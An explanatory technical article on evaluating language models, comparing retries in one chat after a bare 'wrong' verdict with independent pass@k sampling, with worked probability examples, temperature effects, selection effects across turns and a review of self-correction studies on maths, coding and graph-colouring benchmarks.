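# Telling a language model only "wrong": multi-turn retries compared with pass@k sampling

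## Two ways to spend several attempts

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chat assistant, writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model can therefore answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, so making several attempts can raise the chance that at least one is right.

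Suppose two people each give a language model five attempts at the same maths puzzle. The first stays in one chat and replies "wrong, try again" after each wrong answer, until the model gets it right or has used all five attempts. The second opens five new chats and pastes the puzzle into each.

In the fresh chats, the model sees only the question before each of its five attempts. In the single chat, from the second attempt on, it also sees each earlier answer followed by the word "wrong", so the fifth attempt follows four rejected answers and four verdicts. The model does not change between turns, so the rejections can affect later attempts only through this added text.

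Binary feedback indicates only whether an answer was right or wrong. Many experiments on retrying use more detailed feedback. In programming tasks, this is usually test-detail feedback, which shows which tests failed, with the expected and actual output. The checker, which determines whether an answer is right, can be a set of hidden tests, an answer key, a grading model or a person.

### The two measures in symbols

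Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k independent attempts solves, with each attempt made in a fresh chat from the original prompt alone. Sequential success at k is the share of problems that the model solves within k attempts in a single chat, with feedback after each failure. Papers call the sequential measure Seq@K, Succ@k or K-turn accuracy.

Both can be written in one notation, roughly that of Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*. Let x be the prompt, Yₜ the answer at attempt t, Fₜ the feedback on it, and V(Y) the checker's verdict, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Then:

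- for pass@k, the model draws every Yₜ given x alone;
- for sequential success at k, it draws Yₜ given x and the history (Y₁, F₁, …, Yₜ₋₁, Fₜ₋₁).

In both cases, a problem's score is the probability that V(Yₜ) = 1 for at least one t up to k, and a benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

Independence makes the first quantity easy to work out. If a single fresh attempt succeeds with probability p, then k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

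pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) spells out what this formula assumes: for a given problem and setting, the attempts are independent and identically distributed, and the checker makes no mistakes. A conversation has no single p. Write hₜ for the chance that attempt t succeeds when all the attempts before it have failed. Then

sequential success at k = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₖ).

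If the first prompt is the same, then h₁ = p, so the first factor is the same in both formulas. The word "wrong" can raise or lower only h₂ to hₖ.

### Estimating pass@k

Nobody knows p for a real problem, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a finite number of attempts. Making exactly k attempts and noting whether one passed gives a noisy answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, generated more attempts than they needed (n = 200 per problem, for k up to 100), counted the c correct ones, and computed

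1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures.

With n = 10 attempts, c = 3 of them correct and k = 2, there are C(10, 2) = 45 possible pairs. Both attempts are wrong in C(7, 2) = 21 of these pairs, so the pass@2 estimate is 1 − 21/45 = 0.533.

Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate straight into the earlier formula gives a biased estimate, which is too low on average. Here the estimate is 1 − (1 − 0.3)² = 0.51. This calculation is equivalent to drawing the two attempts from the pool of ten with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice.

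There is a second trap, which pushes the other way. The calculation has to come before the averaging over problems. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that if one takes the average success rate s over a benchmark and computes 1 − (1 − s)^k, the result overstates pass@k whenever problems differ in difficulty. They can differ a great deal. Chen and colleagues print three problems from HumanEval, their set of 164 short programming tasks, on which one Codex attempt passes the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula for independent attempts gives these chances of success within k attempts:

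| Problem | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (p = 0.9) | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Middling (p = 0.17) | 0.170 | 0.311 | 0.428 | 0.525 | 0.606 |
| Hard (p = 0.005) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| Average (pass@k) | 0.358 | 0.437 | 0.481 | 0.515 | 0.544 |

The shortcut from the average rate would have put pass@5 at 0.891 instead of 0.544.

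An experimenter cannot regroup the attempts in a conversation the way independent samples can be grouped into the 45 pairs, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. A five-turn conversation also gives the result for three turns if the experimenter ignores the last two, but a steadier estimate requires more whole conversations.

### Temperature

Fresh attempts are only useful if they differ, and the sampling temperature controls how much they vary. Before each token, the model gives every candidate token a score. The software divides the scores by the temperature T and turns the results into probabilities, so a token scoring one point above another is e^(1/T) times as likely to be chosen. That factor is about 2.7 at T = 1 and about 150 at T = 0.2. At T = 0, the software takes the top-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

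Higher temperatures produce more varied attempts but also more errors, so the best temperature depends on k. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that T = 0.2 was best for pass@1 and T = 0.8 for pass@100. Variety helps more at large k because pass@k counts a set of attempts as a success if at least one is correct, regardless of how many fail.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how the chance of answering each question correctly changes with temperature. They typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from four models on three benchmarks. For almost every question, the chance of success either starts at 1 at temperature 0 and falls as the temperature rises, or starts at 0, climbs to a single peak and then falls. At temperature 0 the model always gives the same answer, so five attempts solve exactly the problems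 that one attempt solves, and pass@5 equals pass@1.

In practice, a model can produce different texts from the same prompt even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post, reports that 1,000 completions of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0 included 80 distinct texts, which all shared their first 102 tokens. The post attributes the differences to server load. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order depends on how many requests the server handles at once. These small changes can affect which token is chosen when two have almost equal scores. With software that keeps the order constant, all 1,000 completions were identical.

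*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reproduces the effect on a small scale. It ran one prompt in five different batches of requests, and the text from one batch differed from the others starting at token 58. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) warns that such differences can build up in a long chat because each answer becomes part of the next prompt. Even so, pass@k is not useful at temperature 0. The attempts vary slightly with the traffic on the server, so a score based on that variation has little to do with the model.

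In the single chat, by contrast, the prompt changes at every turn, so the second answer can differ from the first even at temperature 0. Almost any added text might have had the same effect. Orly and colleagues describe a common group of easy questions that the model gets wrong at temperature 0 and usually gets right with a tiny amount of randomness. On questions like these, a message saying "wrong" could help merely because the added text changes the model's default answer, and anyone comparing the result with fresh chats at temperature 0 would attribute the whole improvement to the verdict.

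### What the checker contributes

Both measures score a model with outside help. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k answers. The score drops without that oracle. A version of Codex with further training solved 77.5% of HumanEval problems when the tests picked among 100 attempts, 44.5% when the pick was the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability per token, and 37.7% with a single attempt.

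The gap between producing a right answer and picking it out can be large. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small Llama model attempted competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the best method of choosing an answer without the answer key, among majority voting and learned scoring models, went from 40.50% to 41.41%. Bay and Yearick explain that voting stalls because it converges on the model's most common answer, which is wrong on many hard problems.

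Multi-turn retries depend more on the checker than pass@k does. Pass@k attempts can all be marked at the end, but sequential success requires a verdict after every attempt, which enters the next prompt and determines whether to stop. A model that succeeds on the fourth turn has received three correct outside judgements that its earlier answers were wrong, and a fourth that it could stop. Without them, the user would have been left with the first answer, which was wrong.

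### The retry gain

The retry gain compares the two users by subtracting pass@k from sequential success at k, for the same model, problems and k. A positive gain means that continuing the chat worked better than starting afresh. A gain near zero means that having the rejected answers and the word "wrong" in the chat made little overall difference. The gain can also be negative, for instance if seeing its own wrong answer leads the model to keep giving variants of it.

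Much of the literature instead reports how far accuracy rises from the first turn to the last. That rise is weak evidence that the model used the feedback. Neither sequential success nor pass@k can fall as k grows, because a problem once solved stays solved, and in the table above pass@k climbs from 36% to 54% in five attempts with no feedback. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 problems on its first attempt and 55 within five turns of "wrong, try again", while five fresh chats solve 60. Accuracy rises 15 points over the five turns, but the retry gain is −5 points, and the user would have done better to start a new chat after each wrong answer.

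Plain resampling also produces early gains followed by a plateau, so the shape of the curve does not help distinguish it from multi-turn retries. In the table, the second attempt adds 8 points and the fifth adds 3, simply because the easier problems are solved first.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) shows why the choice of baseline matters. Arimbur gave seven models up to five attempts at HumanEval problems, with the error message after each failure. All seven improved on their first-attempt scores, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points. The runs used temperature 0, where five fresh attempts would have scored about the same as one, so subtracting pass@5 at that setting instead of the first-attempt score would hardly change these gains. A useful baseline needs fresh attempts at a temperature that lets them vary. Arimbur also compares the token efficiency of repair and independent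 resampling, and concludes that repair is increasingly worthwhile for capable models, but this conclusion applies to repair with error messages, not binary feedback.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repairing programs with drawing and testing more independent ones on the same computing budget. They counted every program, including both first drafts and repairs, and compared the results with those from the same number of fresh samples. Counted this way, repair did not always do better. With GPT-4 on a set of harder programming problems, ten drafts with one repair each did 1.05 times as well as 20 fresh programs, while two drafts with ten repairs each did 0.97 times as well as 22.

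A fair comparison therefore uses the same model, problems, checker, temperature, number of attempts and opening prompt for both methods. The opening prompts do not always match. Yen and colleagues tell the model before its first attempt in the conversation that feedback will follow a failure, but they omit this from the pass@k prompts.

Equal temperature is the most likely of these conditions to bias the comparison. Fresh attempts get all their variety from temperature, whereas retries get some from the changing prompt, so a low shared temperature puts fresh attempts at a disadvantage. A sensible remedy is to also report pass@k at the best temperature for that k. This takes little extra work, since Orly and colleagues found that a single temperature tuned to the number of attempts recovers much of what an ideal mixture of temperatures would achieve.

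Retrying in a single chat uses more tokens than making the same number of attempts in fresh chats. Suppose the question takes 500 tokens, each answer 1,000 and each "wrong, try again" 20. Over five fresh chats, the model reads 5 × 500 = 2,500 tokens and writes 5,000, for a total of 7,500. In a single chat it also writes 5,000, but it rereads the whole conversation before each new attempt, so it reads 2,500 + (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × 1,020 = 12,700 tokens, for a total of 17,700. The amount of reread history grows with k(k − 1)/2 for k attempts, so with ten attempts the model reads about 51,000 tokens in a single chat, compared with 5,000 in fresh chats.

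Some designs avoid much of this, such as Arimbur's repair prompt, which includes only the latest failed attempt. The model then reads roughly the same amount each turn, but without seeing its earlier failures. Stopping at the first success saves tokens in either design, provided the checker marks each fresh attempt before the next one starts.

A strict test would give both methods the same token budget, meaning the total text the model may read and write on a problem. In the example above, the second user would then get about eleven fresh chats instead of five. Olausson and colleagues reran their comparison by counting the tokens sampled from the model, and the overall trends stayed the same. But that count covers only what the model writes, and in a chat where the feedback is one word long, most of the extra tokens are ones the model reads.

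## What the word "wrong" can be worth in theory

The retry gain depends on what the model does with an answer the checker rejected. The model might ignore the rejection, never give that answer again, or keep coming back to it.

To compare these cases, suppose the right answer to a puzzle is 12. In a fresh chat, the model has a 0.5 probability of answering 10, a 0.3 probability of answering 12 and a 0.2 probability of answering 15, so its most common answer is wrong.

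### Ignoring, excluding and repeating

A memoryless model draws every answer from the original probabilities, as if the chat contained only the question. Its score therefore equals pass@k, and the retry gain is zero. With p = 0.3, the score is 0.51 for two attempts and 0.657 for three.

Under answer exclusion, the model drops each rejected answer and scales up the probabilities of the others until they add up to 1 again. If it first says 10, then 12 and 15 remain, with 0.3 and 0.2, and the second attempt is right with chance 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If it first says 15, the second attempt is right with chance 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Overall, two attempts succeed with chance

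0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.675.

After two rejections only 12 is left, so three attempts always succeed.

Under repetition, the model gives the rejected answer again with chance r, and otherwise draws from the original probabilities. A repeated answer always fails, so each retry succeeds with chance (1 − r)p, and the chance of success within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − (1 − r)p)^(k − 1).

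With r = 0.5, each retry succeeds with probability 0.15. The probability that at least one of two attempts succeeds is then 0.405, and four retries are slightly less likely to produce a success than two fresh attempts. Real models sometimes behave like this. Yen and colleagues report that some resubmit the same attempt unchanged.

| Attempts | Memoryless (= pass@k) | Exclusion | Repetition, r = 0.5 |
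|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.675 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.657 | 1.000 | 0.494 |
| 4 | 0.760 | 1.000 | 0.570 |
| 5 | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.635 |

The chance r in this model differs from the repeat rate an experimenter would count, because even a memoryless model sometimes repeats itself by accident. Its first wrong answer is 10 in five cases out of seven, and it then gives 10 again half the time. In the other two cases its first wrong answer is 15, which it repeats a fifth of the time. This gives the memoryless model a repeat rate of 41%. With r = 0.5, the rate is 71%. A repeat rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often a fresh attempt would give the same wrong answer by chance.

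### When exclusion helps

Write q for the probability of a particular wrong answer. Rejecting that answer raises the chance of success on the next attempt from p to p/(1 − q), an increase of pq/(1 − q). The model gives that answer first with probability q, so the retry gain from exclusion at two attempts is

p × the sum of q²/(1 − q) over all the wrong answers.

Because q is squared, one likely wrong answer contributes far more than many unlikely ones with the same total probability. The next table keeps p at 0.3 and divides the remaining 0.7 among the wrong answers in different ways.

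| Wrong answers | Two attempts, memoryless | Two attempts, exclusion | Five attempts, memoryless | Five attempts, exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, at 0.7 | 0.510 | 1.000 | 0.832 | 1.000 |
| Two, at 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.510 | 0.675 | 0.832 | 1.000 |
| Seven, at 0.1 each | 0.510 | 0.533 | 0.832 | 0.917 |
| 1,000, at 0.0007 each | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.832 | 0.832 |

Exclusion helps most when the model usually gives the same wrong answer, as with a common misconception. Suppose the model gives one wrong answer 98% of the time, another wrong answer 1% of the time and the right answer 1% of the time. Two fresh attempts have a 0.02 chance of including the right answer. With exclusion, a single "wrong" removes the most common answer and leaves the other two equally likely, so the chance rises to 0.50.

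Exclusion also helps on multiple-choice questions because there are few possible answers. A model guessing blindly among four options has a 0.68 chance of being right at least once in four fresh attempts, but is certain to find the answer within four if it excludes each wrong one. On a true/false question, the first "wrong" reveals the answer. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of self-correction in small language models, attributes some of the improvement it found on multiple-choice and two-way questions to the narrower choice rather than better reasoning. When a bare statement that the previous answer was incorrect replaced the usual hint, the gains were small and inconsistent, although perfect exclusion would have corrected every wrong answer to a two-way question.

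Long programs are at the other end of the table, because a model rarely writes the same 50 lines twice and excluding one rejected program removes almost nothing. A copy with one variable renamed is a different text with the same bug. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) notes that many token sequences share one meaning, and a model that excluded meanings instead of texts would do better. If it had only two wrong approaches, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and dropped each one on rejection, the figures for the puzzle would apply again. But "wrong" does not show whether the error was in the approach or in a single line, and dropping a sound approach because of a typo also excludes correct programs. Long proofs raise the same difficulty. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) found that a bare failure notice brought no advantage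 over memoryless retrying when models wrote proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

### The best possible guesser

Ruling out wrong guesses still leaves the order of the guesses to chance. Information theorists have long studied a guesser who asks "Is it x?" until the answer is yes. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) states that the best strategy is to guess candidates from most to least probable.

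Suppose a model gives its three candidate answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on each of many puzzles, and that these probabilities are reliable, so the first candidate is right on half the puzzles, the second on 30% and the third on 20%. Trying the candidates in that order takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 guesses on average. Drawing them at random in proportion to their probabilities, while excluding those already marked wrong, takes 1.9.

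With three candidates, a memoryless guesser needs 3 guesses on average. A candidate with probability P takes 1/P guesses on average to come up and is the right one with probability P, so it adds P × 1/P = 1 to the expected number of guesses. The average therefore equals the number of candidates, however unequal their probabilities are.

The memoryless guesser can do slightly better by drawing the most likely candidate less often. The optimal strategy is to draw each candidate in proportion to the square root of its probability. *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* (2020) credits this result to the information theorist Sundaresan. In this example, the new probabilities are about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, and the average falls from 3 guesses to 2.9. This would be the same as sampling at temperature 2 if temperature acted on whole answers instead of tokens. Tuning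 the temperature therefore lowers the average by a tenth of a guess here, while remembering the rejected answers lowers it by more than one.

*Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance of success for any strategy that receives only verdicts. With n checks and one final guess, that chance is at most the combined probability of the n + 1 most likely answers. For two attempts at the puzzles above, the limit is 0.8, compared with 0.72 for random draws with exclusion and 0.60 for memoryless draws.

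Being told "wrong" can help very little when there are many equally likely answers. With 1,024 candidates, identifying the right one by elimination takes 1,023 rejections, because the last candidate needs no check. Yueksel shows that each well-chosen bit of other information halves the number of checks here. A hint that rules out half the candidates would save 512 rejections.

### How much information a verdict carries

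If an answer had probability p of being right, learning that it was wrong gives −log₂(1 − p) bits of information, where one bit is the information from a fair coin toss. This is 0.014 bits for p = 0.01, 0.51 bits for p = 0.3 and 3.3 bits for p = 0.9. "Wrong" is more informative the more likely the answer was to be right, and it gives almost no information on a question the model was nearly certain to fail. The average over both possible verdicts is at most one bit, and it is 0.88 bits at p = 0.3.

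The number of bits "wrong" provides depends on what the listener already knows. Someone who knows only that the model solves this puzzle 30% of the time learns 0.51 bits. A guesser with reliable probabilities learns 1 bit after trying the 0.5 candidate, or 0.32 bits after trying the 0.2 candidate. Excluding a candidate with probability q multiplies the probability of every remaining answer by 1/(1 − q), which equals 2 raised to the number of bits. This factor is 2 for the 0.5 candidate and 1.25 for the 0.2 candidate.

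For anyone who reasons by the rules of probability and learns only the verdict, 1/(1 − q) is also the largest factor by which any candidate's probability can grow. The chance that a candidate is right and the verdict is "wrong" cannot exceed the chance that the candidate is right. Dividing both by 1 − q, the chance of hearing "wrong", gives this limit.

However, the number of bits does not limit the score. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes this point about training a model several times and keeping the best run. Choosing among N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits, so picking one run out of eight conveys at most three, but those few bits can come with a large difference in score. Similarly, a series of up to five attempts that stops at the first success can end in six ways (success on one of the five attempts, or none), so the checker supplies at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6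 bits. This limit is the same for fresh chats and for a single chat, whichever solves more problems.

The bits in the verdict don't limit what a model can work out for itself. The answer to a maths puzzle follows from the question, which has been in the prompt from the start. If the model is told "wrong", redoes its arithmetic and finds the slip, the verdict only prompted the extra work. But nothing in the prompt determines a random password, so reasoning can't replace the missing information, and the limit on guessing applies in full.

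More detailed feedback can carry more information. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback* illustrates this with a guesser who predicts coin tosses. Being told "match" or "miss" gives the guesser one bit. Being told that the guess was too optimistic and that the coin seems to favour tails rules out more hypotheses about the coin, so it also helps with later tosses.

### When "wrong" prompts a new diagnosis

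The calculations so far assume that the model's probabilities are fixed, except that it may remove or repeat answers. A rejection might also make the model reconsider the question and raise p. Suppose the model first misreads "at least five" as "more than five", but rereads the question after being told "wrong" and answers 12 with probability 0.6 on each later attempt. The chance of success is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72 within two attempts and 0.888 within three.

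*ReAPO* (2026), which introduces a training method built around retries, describes a case of this kind. The retry message led the model to revisit its first interpretation and reach the right answer. A single case cannot show how often this happens, or whether the model would have read the question correctly in a fresh attempt anyway.

A new diagnosis and exclusion can produce the same score after two attempts. If rereading raised the chance of success on the second attempt from 0.3 to 0.536, the score would be 0.675, exactly as with exclusion. But the two explanations predict different details, which an experimenter can check.

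The most useful check is to measure how often the model gives each wrong answer in fresh chats, then use those frequencies in the formula for the exclusion gain. The result is the most that ruling out a rejected answer could add on the second attempt. Any gain clearly above that needs another explanation. For long programs the predicted gain is close to zero, so a solid gain from retrying would be good evidence that the model had made a new diagnosis, or at least had done more than rule out the rejected answer.

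The relative odds of the remaining answers provide a second check. Excluding one answer leaves these odds unchanged, a property statisticians call independence from irrelevant alternatives. After the checker rejects 15, the odds of 12 against 10 should still be 3 to 5. If 12 is now more likely than 10, the model has learned or inferred something about the puzzle that does not follow from 15 being wrong.

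Exclusion cannot raise a probability of zero, so questions that the model never gets right in fresh chats could be an even cleaner test, but identifying them takes a great many fresh attempts. In the misconception example above, the right answer has probability 0.01 and would be missing from 100 fresh attempts more than a third of the time, yet exclusion raises that probability to about one half on the second attempt.

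Exclusion and rereading also differ in their effect on later turns. With a short list of candidates, excluding wrong answers raises the chance of success at every turn until only the right answer is left (0.3, then 0.54, then 1 in the puzzle). A single rereading raises the chance once, to 0.6, and it stays there.

Almost any added text can change the next answer, so none of these checks shows that the word "wrong" caused the rethinking. To show that, an experiment needs a control that replaces the verdict with a neutral request to answer again.

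### What a gain of zero can hide

A model may be using the feedback even if its retries only match pass@k. Suppose it repeats the rejected answer in 44% of retries and excludes every rejected answer in the other 56%. In the puzzle, its chance of success within two attempts is 0.3 + 0.56 × 0.375 = 0.51, the same as for a memoryless model. Its repeat rate is also close to the 41% that a memoryless model would produce by chance.

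Sorting the retries by the rejected answer distinguishes the mixed model from a memoryless one, which the total success rate after two attempts cannot do. The mixed model's retry succeeds with chance 0.56 × 0.6 = 0.34 after a rejected 10 and 0.56 × 0.375 = 0.21 after a rejected 15, while the memoryless model's succeeds with chance 0.30 after either. A third attempt also separates them, bringing the total chance of success to 0.70 for the mixed model and 0.66 for the memoryless one.

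Gains and losses can also cancel across questions. On 18 puzzles like this one, a model that excludes on seven and repeats with r = 0.5 on the other eleven gains 0.165 on each of the seven and loses 0.105 on each of the eleven. The average retry gain is zero, although the chat changed the chance of success on every question.

### Why success falls from turn to turn

Studies of retries often plot the share of still-unsolved problems that each new attempt solves. This share usually falls, and it would fall even if the model didn't change, because the easier problems are solved first. Pass@k levels off for the same reason. A falling share therefore doesn't by itself show that the model gets worse as the chat goes on.

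Suppose every attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 on the easy half of a benchmark's problems and 0.1 on the hard half, regardless of earlier attempts. The first attempt solves 45% of all the problems, mostly easy ones.

| Attempt | Hard problems among those unsolved | Success on those unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.450 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.227 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.133 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.108 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 0.102 |

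For the second row, the problems left unsolved after the first attempt are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 easy and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 hard, as shares of the whole benchmark. The second attempt solves 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.125 of the benchmark, which is 22.7% of the unsolved 0.55.

Statisticians have known this selection effect for decades. Proschan (2000, reprinting a 1963 paper), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, looked at air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jet aircraft. The pooled data suggested that the failure rate fell over time, but each aircraft had a constant rate. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of released prisoners, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. This can happen even if none of them is reforming. If some were never much inclined to reoffend and others always were, the second group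 returns to prison early, so those still out increasingly come from the first.

The effect also appears when problems vary continuously in difficulty instead of falling into two groups. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) describes difficulty with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The simplest member spreads the success chance p evenly over that range. The share of problems still unsolved after t attempts is then the average of (1 − p)^t, which is 1/(t + 1). The first attempt therefore solves 1/2 of the problems, the second 1/3 of those left, the third 1/4, and so on.

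The same pattern appears with fresh attempts, where no earlier conversation could have made the model's answers worse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used data from repeated fresh attempts at 128 maths problems by the Pythia models, a family of research models. On each problem, the chance that all attempts fail shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as it must if p is constant. The average chance of failure across the problems shrank much more slowly, because a small fraction of very hard problems remained unsolved for many attempts.

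This makes it risky to read a falling curve as a loss of ability. In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) fitted an exponential decay to the effect of successive debugging attempts by 18 models on HumanEval. They concluded that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts. In the table above, success drops by 70% between the first and third attempts even though the model does not change.

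Adnan and Kuhn partly addressed this objection with another experiment. They kept the total at six attempts but cleared the chat at a point chosen from the fitted curve, so the model started again from the problem alone. If selection were the only cause, clearing the chat would make no difference, since the leftover problems are just as hard in a new chat. They tried two restart points with each of nine models, and 16 of the 18 results were better than continuing in the same chat. Llama 3.1 8B went from 72.6% to 82.3% with the earlier restart, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 84.1% to 92.1%.

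Those two gains are hard to attribute to selection, and they suggest that something in the old chats was making the models perform worse, as in the repetition model. Several of the other gains are only one or two of HumanEval's 164 problems. The chats also contained debugging feedback such as error messages, so the result does not directly apply to a bare "wrong".

When problems differ in difficulty, the better method can also depend on the number of attempts. *ReAPO* compares k fresh attempts with k/2 chats of up to two attempts each, using the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition problems from AIME 2025. Fresh attempts did slightly better for small k, but chats did better for large k and matched the success rate of 2,048 fresh attempts with about 1.7 times fewer answers.

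If the chances of success stay fixed, such a reversal cannot happen on a single problem. Each chat of two attempts fails with chance (1 − p)(1 − h), where p is the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds and h is the chance that the retry succeeds. Each pair of fresh attempts fails with chance (1 − p)². The chats therefore do better at every k if h is above p, and worse at every k if h is below p. Apart from noise, the pooled curves can only cross if the retry does worse than a fresh attempt on some problems and better on others. The easier problems largely decide the comparison at small k and the hardest ones at large k, so the most likely explanation is that retries did worse than fresh attempts on problems this model could already solve and better on those it almost never solved.

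## Coding and reasoning benchmarks from 2023 to 2025

The comparison between retries and fresh attempts grew out of a 2023 dispute over self-correction, the idea that a language model can fix its own mistakes if asked to look again. Several papers had reported large gains. Kim, Baldi and McAleer, for example, found improvements of about 7 points on school maths problems and 15 points on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Critics then pointed out that these experiments used the answer key to decide when to stop asking.

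The 2023 and 2024 scores come from models that their developers have since replaced, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 3. These scores are a poor guide to how a current model would do, but the study designs are still useful to know because later studies reuse them.

### The answer key as a stopping rule

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the disputed experiments in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered a question, then reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds. One version of the experiment stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key, while the other always ran both rounds.

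| Accuracy (%) | School maths (GSM8K) | Everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) | Multi-step trivia (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5, stopping by the key | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-3.5, no key | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, stopping by the key | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4, no key | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

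Both versions sent the model the same request to find problems with its answer, and neither used the word "wrong". The answer key determined only whether the request was sent. Every score rose when the key was used, but every score fell without it because the models also changed answers that had been right.

Huang and colleagues tested whether random guessing could explain the multiple-choice gains. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options. After a wrong first answer, a random guess among the other four is right a quarter of the time, and if that fails, a guess among the remaining three is right a third of the time. Two guesses therefore fix 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2 of the wrong first answers, which would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% and GPT-4's from 82.0% to 91.0%.

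GPT-3.5 scored 89.7%, slightly better than the guesser, and GPT-4 scored 85.5%, clearly worse. On its sample of 200 questions, this means GPT-4 corrected 7 of its 36 wrong answers, while random guessing would have corrected 18 on average. One likely reason is that GPT-4 often kept its first choice.

The random guesser is a case of answer exclusion in which all the remaining options are equally likely. It is a useful check on multiple-choice gains, but it differs from pass@k because a model that strongly favors one wrong option would keep choosing it in fresh chats too. GPT-4's retries could therefore score below the guesser and still score above its own fresh attempts. Huang and colleagues did not compare the answer-key results with fresh attempts, although they used the default temperature of 1, at which fresh answers vary.

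GPT-3.5's maths score rose from 75.9% to 84.3% after two corrections, leaving 15.7% of the problems unsolved. Two more fresh attempts would have matched that if each had solved about 19% of the problems still open, since 24.1 × 0.81 × 0.81 ≈ 15.7. That rate seems easily achievable for a model that solves three quarters of the set on its first try. Each correction also took two calls to the model, one for the review and one for the new answer, so the same number of calls would have allowed five fresh attempts in total instead of three.

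Huang and colleagues tested debate, a related method in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With the number of responses held equal, debate did no better than a majority vote over independent answers.

### Graph colouring and the lucky guess

*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 with both retries and fresh attempts on 100 graph-colouring puzzles. The graphs had 10 to 17 points, with an average of 24 links between them. GPT-4 had to colour every point from a limited set of colours so that no two linked points matched. A short program can check a colouring with certainty.

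GPT-4 solved 16% of the puzzles on its first attempt, at temperature 0. It then got up to 15 retries in the same chat, stopping once the checking program confirmed a correct answer. In the binary version, GPT-4 was told only that its colouring was incorrect and asked for a correct one. Of the two more detailed versions, one listed the first pair of linked points with matching colours, and the other listed every such pair.

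All three versions solved roughly 40% of the puzzles, and the differences between them were insignificant. Stechly and colleagues then sampled 15 separate answers to each puzzle at temperature 1, without feedback, and counted a puzzle as solved if any answer was right. This also gave 40%. They concluded that the gains came from making several guesses and having an outside checker identify a correct one.

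The retry gain in this experiment was therefore close to zero. A puzzle with 14 points and three colours has about 4.8 million possible answers, so answer exclusion could hardly have raised the gain unless GPT-4 strongly favoured a few colourings.

The two 40% figures give only a rough comparison. The chats allowed 16 attempts at temperature 0, while there were 15 fresh answers at temperature 1. With 100 puzzles, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so a modest gain or loss could have gone undetected. The equal totals also don't show whether both methods solved the same puzzles.

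Many of the puzzles were probably too hard for either method. If each attempt had the same 16% chance of success on any puzzle, 15 independent attempts per puzzle would have solved 93% of them.

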